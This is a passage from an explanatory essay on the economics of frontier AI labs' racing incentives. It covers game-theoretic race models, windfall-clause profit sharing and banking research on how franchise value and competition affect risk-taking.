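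Protection from the rival's progress can instead make joint pacing unsustainable. Suppose each firm's customers ignored the other firm's product but still paid more for every improvement to the model they used. Then β would fall toward zero while α stayed at 2, and the lower cutoff would rise toward 1.0. At β = 0.1 the cutoff would be 0.95, which is above the hazard of 0.9, so the firms could no longer sustain pacing. This kind of moat removes each firm's gain from the other's restraint, which was part of what made joint pacing worthwhile.

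A moat helps a lab to pause if the lab keeps earning revenue without improving its models. A three-year, fixed-price contract for an existing model provides that revenue, but a contract that requires the lab to supply the best model available might not. If new customers choose the most capable lab once and then stay for years, α could rise, because a small improvement today would bring in years of income.

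Revenue from loyal customers also covers the bills that continue during a pause. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multiyear commitments. A lab with obligations that large needs income throughout a pause, however far ahead its models are.

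### When rivals cannot see the newest models

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, which real labs cannot do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. Until its release, a new capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk.

Between the two cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if it sees evidence that the other has stopped pacing. The lag weakens this threat. A firm that secretly starts to race has L units of time before its rival can notice, and by then it has a hidden lead of L × (1 − g). The rival can race in response but can't close the gap, since both firms are now at full speed.

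With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a lag of at most about 0.61 units of time. By then, a firm that cheated would be about 0.3 units of capability ahead. The values are illustrative, and a unit of time does not correspond to any particular number of months. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff however short the lag is, but at or above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag, because each firm prefers to pace even without the threat. Joint racing remains possible at every lag.

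Knowing rivals' positions could raise the risk in the one-shot race, but firms that can change speed at any time can use that knowledge to hold each other to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR work inside the labs.

Their version with a lag leaves out any danger from unreleased models. Gan counts training a stronger model as a hazard in itself, which secrecy does not delay. If the danger came before the income, cheating would be less profitable, and firms could probably sustain pacing with a somewhat longer lag.

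## How bigger prizes and more rivals speed up the race

A lab loses less by pausing if its customers will stay through the pause, but the prospect of such loyal customers also makes winning worth more to every lab that doesn't have them yet. Suppose three evenly matched labs are each building a model that could win most of a market, and that share is worth $50 billion a year in profit. Skipping a month of testing to finish sooner would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 35%. That increase is worth $1 billion in expected profit if customers will move on after a year, and about $10 billion, before discounting, if they will stay for ten.

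Real labs usually have some customers to keep and others to win. The effect of a more durable market position therefore depends on whose profits it protects and how much a lab can improve its chances by hurrying.

### What a lab wants in return for a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. In Gan's model, N labs develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

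A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a base value, B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest depends on timing. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

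Danger adds up over the whole period, and a total hazard of H means that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan calls the fall in total hazard when every lab takes a month longer the value of a month, V. If one lab delays alone by a month, its expected payoff changes in three ways:

- It gains V / N from the lower risk, because its own AI accounts for only 1/N of the industry's hazard.
- It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it waits longer for its money.
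- Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected value, B + Π/N, gives a loss of κ × (N − 1) × π / N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π / (Π + N × B).

The lab accepts the delay if the gain is at least as large as the two losses. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

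The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize three times each lab's base value, so π is 0.5. The first term is then 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. A common rule binds every lab at once, so a delay changes no lab's odds, and the labs count all the hazard it removes. The hurdle is then only the discount rate, r, or 0.25% a month.

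In Gan's model, three racing labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three took one more month, the risk would fall to about 73%, but no lab gains by doing so alone. The contest for the prize accounts for most of the 8.3% hurdle. Discounting adds 0.25 points, and the hazard externality, the part of the risk that each lab's speed imposes on the others, adds 0.5 points.

### What happens when the prize grows

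The table gives Gan's results for different prizes and contests, with each lab's base value unchanged.

| Three labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest half as decisive, or prize one-third as large | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
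| Baseline | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize three times as large | 12% | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 15.8% | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |

These figures come from scenario inputs and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chooses the κ that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. At that level of research, a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. The contest's large share of the hurdle is therefore not evidence about real labs. The direction of the effect is more useful. A larger prize, or a contest that depends more on timing, raises the hurdle.

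Two kinds of moat have different effects in the formula. If customers get locked in to whichever lab finishes first, Π grows and labs race harder. If each lab keeps its existing customers whoever finishes first, B grows instead. Doubling B lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to about 5.8%, because each lab has more to lose in a catastrophe and relatively less to win.

Shrinking the prize would slow these labs, and so would making them count all the hazard from their own research. If they did so while still competing for the prize, the hurdle would fall to 2.75% and the risk to 33%. Competition and uncounted hazard make each other worse, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates needs only a third as much reason to hurry. Removing the contest therefore closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it happens first, but 39% of that gap if the labs already count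 all their own hazard.

The prize also explains less when the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed, the two figures fall to 69% and 20%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone are enough to push labs beyond the assumed level of research. Managers who think the risk is that low would race even if the prize did not depend on speed.

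### How much a small advantage decides

Decisiveness is how strongly a small advantage in speed or strength raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who added luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, measure it with a number, m. If one team's score is higher by d, the odds in its favor are e^(m × d) to 1. At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win, and at very high m, the team with the higher score almost always wins.

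Under this model's payoffs, if two teams know they are equally capable and losing to a rival is as bad for them as a disaster, each chooses a safety level of 2 / m, or full safety if m is 2 or less.

| m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level of two level teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |

Cutting corners hurts a team that would have won anyway, so it is worthwhile only if it has a good chance of changing who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when teams do not know their rivals' capabilities, risk always rises as the race becomes more decisive, meaning less dependent on luck, unless the risk is zero. When all capabilities are public, they prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one that luck decides.

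The model's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944, and the team went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in those years, which would have made speed more important at any level of decisiveness.

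Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, because developers know what improves it. That describes successive AI models fairly well. But the technical race can be decisive even when the commercial race is not. If customers can easily switch to a better model next month, arriving first doesn't determine who earns the profits. Long contracts and high switching costs would make early arrival matter more, which would raise both κ in Gan's model and the prize.

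### When nobody can get ahead

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. The labs then work from the same frontier and reach each level of capability on the same day. No lab can win the prize by arriving early, so the contest disappears.

Publishing also removes the hazard externality. Suppose one of three labs raises its research share by three percentage points. If it keeps its findings private, it gets all the time saved by those three points, while industry hazard rises only as much as if every lab had added one point. If it publishes, hazard rises by the same amount, but the lab saves only a third as much time, because its research advances the shared frontier a third as much as it would have advanced the lab's own. Each lab then makes the same trade-off between the danger and its own discounting as under a common rule, and the hurdle falls to 0.25%.

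This reverses the usual argument for moats, since the labs slow down because none of them can have a lead. However, Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power and leaves customers' payments out of the labs' objective, so the result doesn't show whether labs with no lead and no pricing power could pay for safety research.

Real releases fall short of complete publication. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as it waits, and with Gan's κ, a three-month wait still multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25. A lab may also keep some research private, which brings back its reason to hurry. Releasing a model's weights reveals much less than publishing everything the lab learned while building it. Publication also helps foreign developers, who are outside Gan's model. Gan presents the result as a benchmark and does not claim that labs would publish everything without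 outside enforcement.

### Two rivals, three or more

Models of the race differ on whether more rivals make it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams matter only because they make a close second more likely. In Gan's main version, every extra lab raises the hurdle. Polborn (2025) finds in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that two rivals are the worst case and that additional rivals make everyone more careful.

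In Polborn's model, players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them beyond an unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. A player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology raised to the power α, which measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. All players end up equally reckless, because any player more careful than the most reckless one could match it and improve its odds of winning without adding to the risk of catastrophe. The player that values winning most determines how much restraint the group can exercise.

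The table compares the two models. The Gan columns use the baseline formulas above. The last column uses Polborn's example, in which the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and α = 30. At that α, a technology 1% stronger than a rival's has about 35% better odds of beating it.

| Labs | Gan: hurdle if total hazard is fixed | Gan: chance of catastrophe if total hazard is fixed | Gan: hurdle if hazard per lab is fixed | Polborn: chance of catastrophe |
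| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% | 0.75% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 53% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 39% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% | 35% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% | 32% |

In both models, the extra chance of winning from a little more speed or recklessness is proportional to (N − 1) / N², where N is the number of labs. That is 1/4 for two labs, 2/9 for three and 4/25 for five. With more rivals, a small improvement is less likely to put a lab ahead of them all, so the reward for recklessness falls.

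The models differ in what a lab risks by moving faster. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so each new lab reduces the danger that the others add by speeding up. That danger falls faster than the reward for speed does. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone sets the risk, and a player that takes more risk than the others bears the full loss of a catastrophe, however many rivals there are.

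Gan also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard. The contest term in this version has the same mathematical form as Polborn's, and it peaks at two or three labs depending on the size of the prize. It peaks at two when winning is worth less than a lab would lose in a catastrophe. Gan sets the prize at three times that loss, which puts the peak at three. Total risk in Gan's calculations still rises from one lab to five because each lab adds a new source of danger, whereas a fourth equally careful lab adds no danger in Polborn's model.

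The effect of adding another lab therefore depends on whether the dangers from different labs add up. If labs use similar methods and would fail in similar ways, an additional careful lab might add little risk, as in Polborn's model. If each lab could cause its own separate accident, Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab fits better. Polborn's figures are also for the safest equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium too for everyone to be completely reckless, since a player surrounded by reckless rivals gains nothing by being careful.

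*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe. This result differs from Polborn's earlier one partly because safety now uses resources that could have gone into speed, whereas restrictions in the earlier model used no resources directly.

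Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size, but they race even when it is larger and achieving AGI has negative expected value. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. This supports the idea that a profitable lab can be more cautious, but only in a market with few rivals.

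A real entrant falls between these cases. It brings new investment and new dangers, but also competes with existing labs for chips and researchers. Gan and Polborn agree on the step from one lab to two, which adds more risk than any later step in the table. Having any close rival may therefore matter more for safety incentives than whether there are three or five.

### When a worse disaster does not slow the race

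One might expect labs to stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would make no difference. Two players compete to deploy AGI worth V, which is safe with probability q. Deployment costs the leader I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. If S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, the payoffs are

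leader: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

follower: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D.

The expected cost of a catastrophe, (1 − q) × D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If q = 0.5, I = 1, D = 10 and the follower gets nothing, leading beats following whenever V is above 2, but the leader expects to gain only if V is above 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where each player prefers to deploy first even though it expects a loss. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 22 and leaves the lower one at 2. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which deployment is irrational for the group, without making anyone deploy sooner.

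The argument assumes that the rival will deploy at once if the player waits. At V = 5 in this example, leading is worth −3.5 and following −5, so a player that expects its rival to deploy should go first. But if neither deploys, neither loses anything, so a player that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, and a large D is then a strong reason to wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm that slows down reduces the danger for a while, a higher hazard widens the range in which pacing can last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a player can bring about the race it fears.

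Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would help a leader whose rival is far from deploying, because the leader could ignore the rival for a time and decide on the merits, even inside the suicide region. But near the end of the race, a laggard that sees it is about to lose everything may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a smaller prize.

### Sharing the prize in advance

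In Tan's model, giving the follower part of the value raises the point at which leading beats following, but the share has to be large to close the suicide region. With the numbers above, a quarter of the value moves that point only from 2 to 4, and closing the region takes about 45%. The required share approaches half as the disaster gets worse. In Gan's scenario, the risk would fall from 75% to 49% if the winner gave away two-thirds of the prize to causes that no lab valued.

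The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, a promise by firms to donate part of any enormous profits they make. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes it mainly as a way to distribute the benefits of AI. Firms can sign it while such profits are still unlikely, so the promise costs them little at first.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often do better by signing, because they value the added safety more than the money. In one of their examples, two firms consider losing to a rival half as bad as a disaster. Before they know who is ahead, they gain from pledging the whole prize if they consider donating it at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. With five firms the race is more dangerous, and the same formula gives a limit of about 67%, so they would sign even if they considered donating the prize worse than losing it to a rival.

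A firm that knows it is ahead can still gain from an agreement to donate part of the prize. Suppose a leader's safety level is 0.5 and it considers donating the prize 40% as bad as a disaster. If all firms pledge to donate 62.5% of the prize if they win, the gap between winning and losing shrinks enough for the leader to reach full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But a leader whose lead already allows full safety only loses money by signing the pledge, so the labs with the largest leads are the least likely to agree to share.

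Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that a windfall clause would mainly benefit the winning firm's managers and concentrate wealth and power in them. If those managers choose where the donations go, winning may become more attractive to the people who decide how fast to develop. Independent control of the money would help, but it would not distribute any military or political power that came with winning.

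Investors are another obstacle, because a firm that has not signed can promise them higher returns. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Signing early would then not put a firm at a disadvantage, but any one firm could block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

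## What banking shows about profits and risk-taking

Sharing the prize reduces what labs can gain by hurrying. Profits from an existing business also discourage risk-taking, because they give a lab something to lose. Economists have studied this effect mostly in banks, which can easily take risks at other people's expense.

### Why a profitable bank refuses a gamble

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion in insured deposits. It pays depositors 4% and makes safe loans at 5%, which leaves a profit of $10 million a year. It could instead make risky loans, with a 95% chance of earning $54.7 million in interest and a 5% chance of losing $200 million. The risky loans return about $42 million on average, less than the $50 million from safe loans. But if they go bad, the owners lose only the bank, and the deposit insurer repays the depositors. Switching to risky loans therefore raises the owners' average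 profit from $10 million to about $14 million.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, explain why a bank might still refuse. In their model, a regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors in full. A bank whose gamble fails therefore loses its franchise value, V, the present value of its future profits. It gambles only if

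g > q × δV.

Here g is the immediate gain from gambling, q is the added chance of failure, and δ is the discount factor, or what a dollar received next year is worth today.

If δ = 0.9, a profit of $10 million a year gives a franchise value of $100 million. That includes this year's profit, so a failure at the end of the year would cost the owners δV, or $90 million. If a gamble brings in $4 million but carries a 5% chance of failure, the expected loss from failure is $4.5 million, so the bank refuses it. If the yearly profit were half as large, the expected loss would be $2.25 million and the bank would take the gamble.

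A much smaller change would be enough in this example. If rivals forced the bank to pay depositors 4.1% instead of 4%, its profit would fall to $9 million and the gamble would roughly break even. Hellmann and colleagues prove that once competition for deposits is strong enough, and no rule prevents it, every bank gambles.

### Why profits have to last

A high profit deters gambling only if the owners expect to go on earning it. Suppose the bank still makes $10 million a year, but a new competitor has a 20% chance each year of wiping out its profits for good. Next year's profit then has only an 80% chance of arriving, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The bank's future profits are worth about $26 million instead of $90 million. A 5% chance of losing them has an expected cost of about $1.3 million, so the bank takes the $4 million gamble.

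The table gives the largest gain that the bank would refuse, with the same 5% chance of failure.

| Yearly chance that the profits vanish | Profit of $5 million a year | Profit of $10 million | Profit of $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $2.3 million | $4.5 million | $9.0 million |
| 5% | $1.5 million | $2.9 million | $5.9 million |
| 20% | $0.6 million | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |
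| 50% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |

At a 20% yearly risk, the bank would have to earn about $31 million a year before it refused a gain of $4 million. A secure profit of $5 million a year deters the bank more than an insecure profit of $10 million. By the same reasoning, an AI lab with a modest margin and customers who will stay for years may have more to lose than a lab with twice the profit and a lead of a few weeks.

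### Why capital rules may not replace lost profits

Regulators usually try to prevent gambling by requiring banks to hold more capital, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first. Hellmann and colleagues show that this can encourage gambling instead, because capital is expensive.

Suppose the bank has to raise $20 million from investors who want a 12% return, and it can earn only 5% on the money. The owners now have another $20 million to lose, but the yearly profit falls by $1.4 million. At δ = 0.9, that reduces the later profits at stake by $12.6 million, which is less than the added $20 million, so the rule still makes gambling less attractive. For more patient owners, with δ = 0.95, the reduction is $26.6 million, so they have less to lose than before and the rule makes gambling more attractive.

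Hellmann and colleagues study an alternative, a ceiling on deposit rates. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on each extra deposit, so it can afford to draw savers away from careful banks by offering a slightly better rate. A ceiling prevents this and protects every bank's profits. Compared with a capital requirement alone, a ceiling combined with a smaller capital requirement can make banks better off and leave depositors equally well off.

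Japan adopted such a ceiling in 1947 to stop banks from ruining one another's profits, and the United States had one until shortly before its savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion. American banks that could not compete on rates instead gave away toasters, advertised and opened more branches, which used up some of the protected profits. Savers may also move their money out of deposits if they can buy other financial products.

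AI labs could face a version of the capital problem. Requiring each lab to hold a large reserve against damages would give its owners more to lose in a disaster, but would also make their business less valuable to keep.

### What happened when American banks faced more competition

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, but serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested the hypothesis that competition had caused these problems by reducing banks' franchise value, which led banks to buy riskier assets and hold less capital. An earlier working paper, Keeley (1988), used data on 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that falling franchise values were associated with rising risk, according to Furlong and Kwan (2005) in *Market-to-Book,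 Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*.

That pattern alone can't show that lower profits caused the risk-taking. Deregulation often reduces profits and opens new ways to gamble at the same time, as Hellmann and colleagues point out in discussing the East Asian crises of the 1990s.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, have a better way to isolate the effect of competition. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. Between 1982 and 1995 they began letting them in at different times, often from only some states. Banks also tend to expand into nearby markets. So when California let in banks from Arizona, a bank in southern California faced more new competition than one in northern California, even though both had the same state laws and economy.

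Jiang and colleagues used these differences to study 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They estimate that moving a company from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raises both the volatility of its shares and their average loss on the worst 5% of trading days by about 50%. Competition also reduced profits and franchise value, and pushed banks toward new customers and income from sources other than lending. The version published six years later, Jiang and colleagues (2023), also reports a loss of pricing power.

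This is the strongest evidence here for the franchise-value argument, but it measures risk by share prices. When a bank's profits are thin, shocks affect them proportionally more, so its shares can become more volatile even if its managers make the same loans as before. The shift toward new customers and other sources of income suggests that managers also changed their behavior.

Earlier research on the same deregulation suggested the opposite. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that bad loans became less common after states relaxed their rules, apparently because efficient banks grew at the expense of inefficient ones. Deregulation both exposes a bank to new rivals and lets it enter new markets, so its overall effect does not come from competition alone. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019) built a measure that separates the two changes. They found that competition raised what banks paid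 for deposits and cut their margins, and that banks took more risk in response.

Furlong and Kwan studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that franchise value restrained risk-taking strongly in the early years, when it was low on average, but less strongly later, although average franchise value had risen substantially. They think higher capital and closer attention from lenders and supervisors had partly replaced it as a restraint. If so, the prospect of valuable future profits restrains risk-taking most where other restraints are weak.

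### How less competition can make banks riskier

Most of the early theory assumed that banks choose their risks directly. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, objected that the theory missed ways in which a concentrated market makes banks riskier. For example, a bank with few rivals can charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more have more reason to take bigger risks.

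Suppose a company borrows $100. It can choose a safe project that returns $112, or a risky one that has a 60% chance of returning $116 and otherwise returns nothing. If the interest is $4, the safe project leaves the company $8 and the risky one leaves it $7.20 on average, so it chooses the safe project. If the interest is $8, the safe project leaves $4 and the risky one $4.80 on average, so it chooses the risky project, which fails 40% of the time, and the bank bears most of that loss. High rates can also drive away careful borrowers, who expect to repay in full.

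The economists David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that cheaper loans may default less often, but they also bring in less interest from the borrowers who repay, and that interest covers the losses on the others. Suppose competition cuts a bank's rate from 8% to 6% on $100 million of loans. If defaults fall from 5% to 4% and each default loses the whole loan, the bank saves $1 million in bad loans but gives up about $1.8 million in interest. If defaults fall to 2% instead, the savings exceed the lost interest. In their model, the risk of bank failure can be U-shaped, falling as the first few competitors enter and rising as more follow.

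This disagreement affected policy. In an earlier version of their argument, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) blamed the older theory for encouraging regulators to respond to instability with mergers that reduced competition. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, governments exempted banks from parts of competition law for decades because they feared instability. The OECD now thinks competition can support stability under some conditions.

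Comparisons between countries suggest that those conditions matter a lot. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens describe a study of banks in 79 countries from 1994 to 2009 on the economics site VoxEU. They measured market power by how far a bank's prices exceed its marginal costs, and safety by a Z-score. A bank with a Z-score of 10 would go broke only if its return on assets fell ten standard deviations below its average. On average, a one-standard-deviation drop in market power was associated with a 20% lower Z-score, such as 8 instead of 10.

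The relationship between market power and safety varied widely, and in some countries banks with more market power were less safe. Competition reduced safety more where deposit insurance was more generous, as the franchise-value argument predicts, because the insurer bears more of the loss. The effect was also stronger where banks faced tighter limits on their activities and where they had similar sources of income. In a scenario that combined all three conditions, the same loss of market power reduced the Z-score by 38%. Stricter capital requirements did not weaken the effect. However, a bank's profits are used to calculate both its market power and its Z-score, so some of the average relationship may come from the calculation more than from how banks behave.

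Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability in either direction. The average estimate remained small after they corrected for publication bias and likely errors in study design. Each study's result depended systematically on its definitions of competition and stability.

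The studies by Jiang and Bisetti and their colleagues appeared after this review. They deserve more weight than any single estimate in the review because they isolate the effect of competition better than most earlier work, but they cover one country over a limited period. Banking evidence supports the claim that losing secure profits can make a firm take more risk, but it doesn't show that concentrated industries are generally safer.

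### Who pays when an AI lab's gamble fails

These studies are about banks, so applying them to AI labs is an inference. Boyd and de Nicoló's argument about borrowers may not apply, because a customer who pays more for an AI model has no obvious reason to use it more recklessly. The cushion in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model has a clearer counterpart, since a lab with a good margin can survive a bad year or a delayed release.

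Banks gamble because someone else covers part of the loss. An AI lab has no insured depositors, and its investors bear most of its ordinary business losses. But nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in the lab.

Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn Alder, the invented lab with a six-month lead, an extra $1 billion but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster that closes the company. If Alder's later profits are worth $500 billion, that risk costs its owners an expected $500 million, so they gain by releasing early. If the disaster would also do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else, the expected damage to others is $50 billion, fifty times the extra $1 billion Alder earns. Franchise value makes the owners more careful, but only in proportion to their own loss, however large the harm to others.

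The banking model also assumes that a failed gamble always closes the bank. No regulator examines AI labs each year and shuts down those whose gambles fail. A lab that caused serious harm might lose customers, pay damages or face government orders, but it might also stay in business. If only half of failed gambles ended a firm's profits, the deterrent would be half as strong. In the bank example, the expected loss would fall from $4.5 million to $2.25 million, and the bank would gamble. Bank-style supervision of labs could make the penalty more certain.

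Failure is also easier to recognize in a bank than in an AI lab, because a bank that cannot repay its depositors has a shortfall in its accounts. A lab that skips tests may sell a flawed model for months or years before anyone finds the flaw, and by then the managers who skipped the tests may have left.

### Whether caution protects a lab's future profits

A careful bank is certain to keep its franchise in the model of Hellmann and colleagues, whereas a careful lab may lose its customers to a rival while it runs more tests. Suppose the bank in the example faced a 3% chance of losing its later profits even if it refused to gamble, and the usual 5% if it gambled and kept its customers. Gambling would add only two percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $1.8 million, so the bank would gamble for a gain of $4 million. If caution and gambling were equally likely to end its profits, even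 a huge franchise value would give it no reason to be careful.

This is probably the most important difference between a bank and a frontier lab. It matters little for a lab whose customers would stay through a delay, but a great deal for one that is ahead only because it works quickly. Higher profits could even give the second kind of lab more reason to hurry.

For the same reason, a lab's market value is a poor guide to how careful it will be. Banking researchers often estimate franchise value by comparing a bank's market value with its book value, the accounting value of what it owns minus what it owes. Investors may value an AI lab highly because they expect it to keep its current customers, or because they hope it will win a much larger market later. Only the profits a lab would keep by being careful are comparable to a bank's franchise value; the hope of winning a larger market is closer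 to the prize in the race models.

Investors and managers also have to care about distant profits. If they expect AI to change so fast that today's products will be worthless in two years, they have little to lose after that, whatever the current margin. A lab running out of money has a similar problem. Banking researchers call it "gambling on resurrection" when a nearly insolvent bank takes a large risk because only a win can save it. Beck and colleagues found that distressed banks were more likely to take aggressive risks where competition was stronger. A struggling lab could make the same kind of gamble by releasing a model it had barely tested.

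One lab's carelessness can also make carelessness more profitable for the others, even if they all have loyal customers. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, one bank's failure doesn't end the others' profits, but a sufficiently bad AI disaster could end every lab's, as it does in Gan's race model. A careful lab with reckless rivals would therefore have less future profit to protect. Suppose rivals create a 10% chance each year of a disaster that closes the whole industry. The bank's effective discount factor would fall to 0.81. Its expected loss from gambling would fall to about $2.1 million, less than the $4 million gain, so it would gamble.

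### Firms too important to close

A government may hesitate to let a very large firm fail. Under a 1991 American law, officials can protect all of a bank's creditors if its failure would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. They need a two-thirds vote of the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, and the Treasury secretary's approval. Furlong and Kwan note that the law may have made support for the largest banks seem more certain. The ten largest bank holding companies held 35% of the industry's assets in 1992 and 61% in 2004.

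How a government rescue affects risk-taking depends on whether it protects a bank's owners or only its creditors. If the government repays lenders but closes the bank, the owners still lose their franchise value. The rescue still encourages risk, because lenders who expect to be repaid have little reason to charge a risky bank more. If the government keeps the bank open and leaves its owners in place, they also keep much of their future profit, so they have less reason to be careful. The prospect of a rescue can also raise a bank's market value, so a high value may partly reflect government support.

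A dominant AI lab could benefit from the same hesitation if hospitals, companies or the armed forces depended on its models. After an accident, a government might order changes but keep the service running under the same owners. The moat would then increase the lab's future profits while reducing the chance that an accident would end them. If the moat doubled those profits but halved that chance, the lab would have no more reason to be careful than before.

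## Whether monopoly profits pay for long-term research

A lab with a secure market has a business worth protecting, and it may also have money for research that takes ten years to pay off. Much safety research is this slow to pay off because its results may matter mostly for models that don't exist yet. Rivals can also use whatever a lab publishes. The usual precedent is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, where the transistor was invented.

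### What makes a firm pay for distant benefits

Suppose a research program costs $100 million today and will produce $1 billion of value in ten years. The program is worth $386 million to a firm that discounts future money at 10% a year and expects to keep all the value. If rivals will copy the results and take half the value, it is worth $193 million, still more than it costs. If the firm also has a 10% chance each year of losing its market for good, the program is worth only about $67 million, and the firm turns it down.

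A monopolist is better placed to profit from long-term research, since it has no rivals to copy the results and expects to be in business when they arrive. But a chief executive who will leave in three years, and whose bonus depends on this year's profit, has little reason to start such research.

Economists have long disagreed about whether monopolists do more research. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power drive much of technical progress, because they can finance research and expect to profit from it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product displaces the monopolist's old one. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from an old product and could replace it with one that would earn $130 million. It would gain only $30 million a year, while a newcomer that took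 the whole market with the same invention would gain $130 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer will pay for it.

Arrow's argument is weaker if the monopolist expects a newcomer to succeed, because the monopolist then stands to lose the $100 million if it doesn't invent. That gives it as much reason to invent as the newcomer has.

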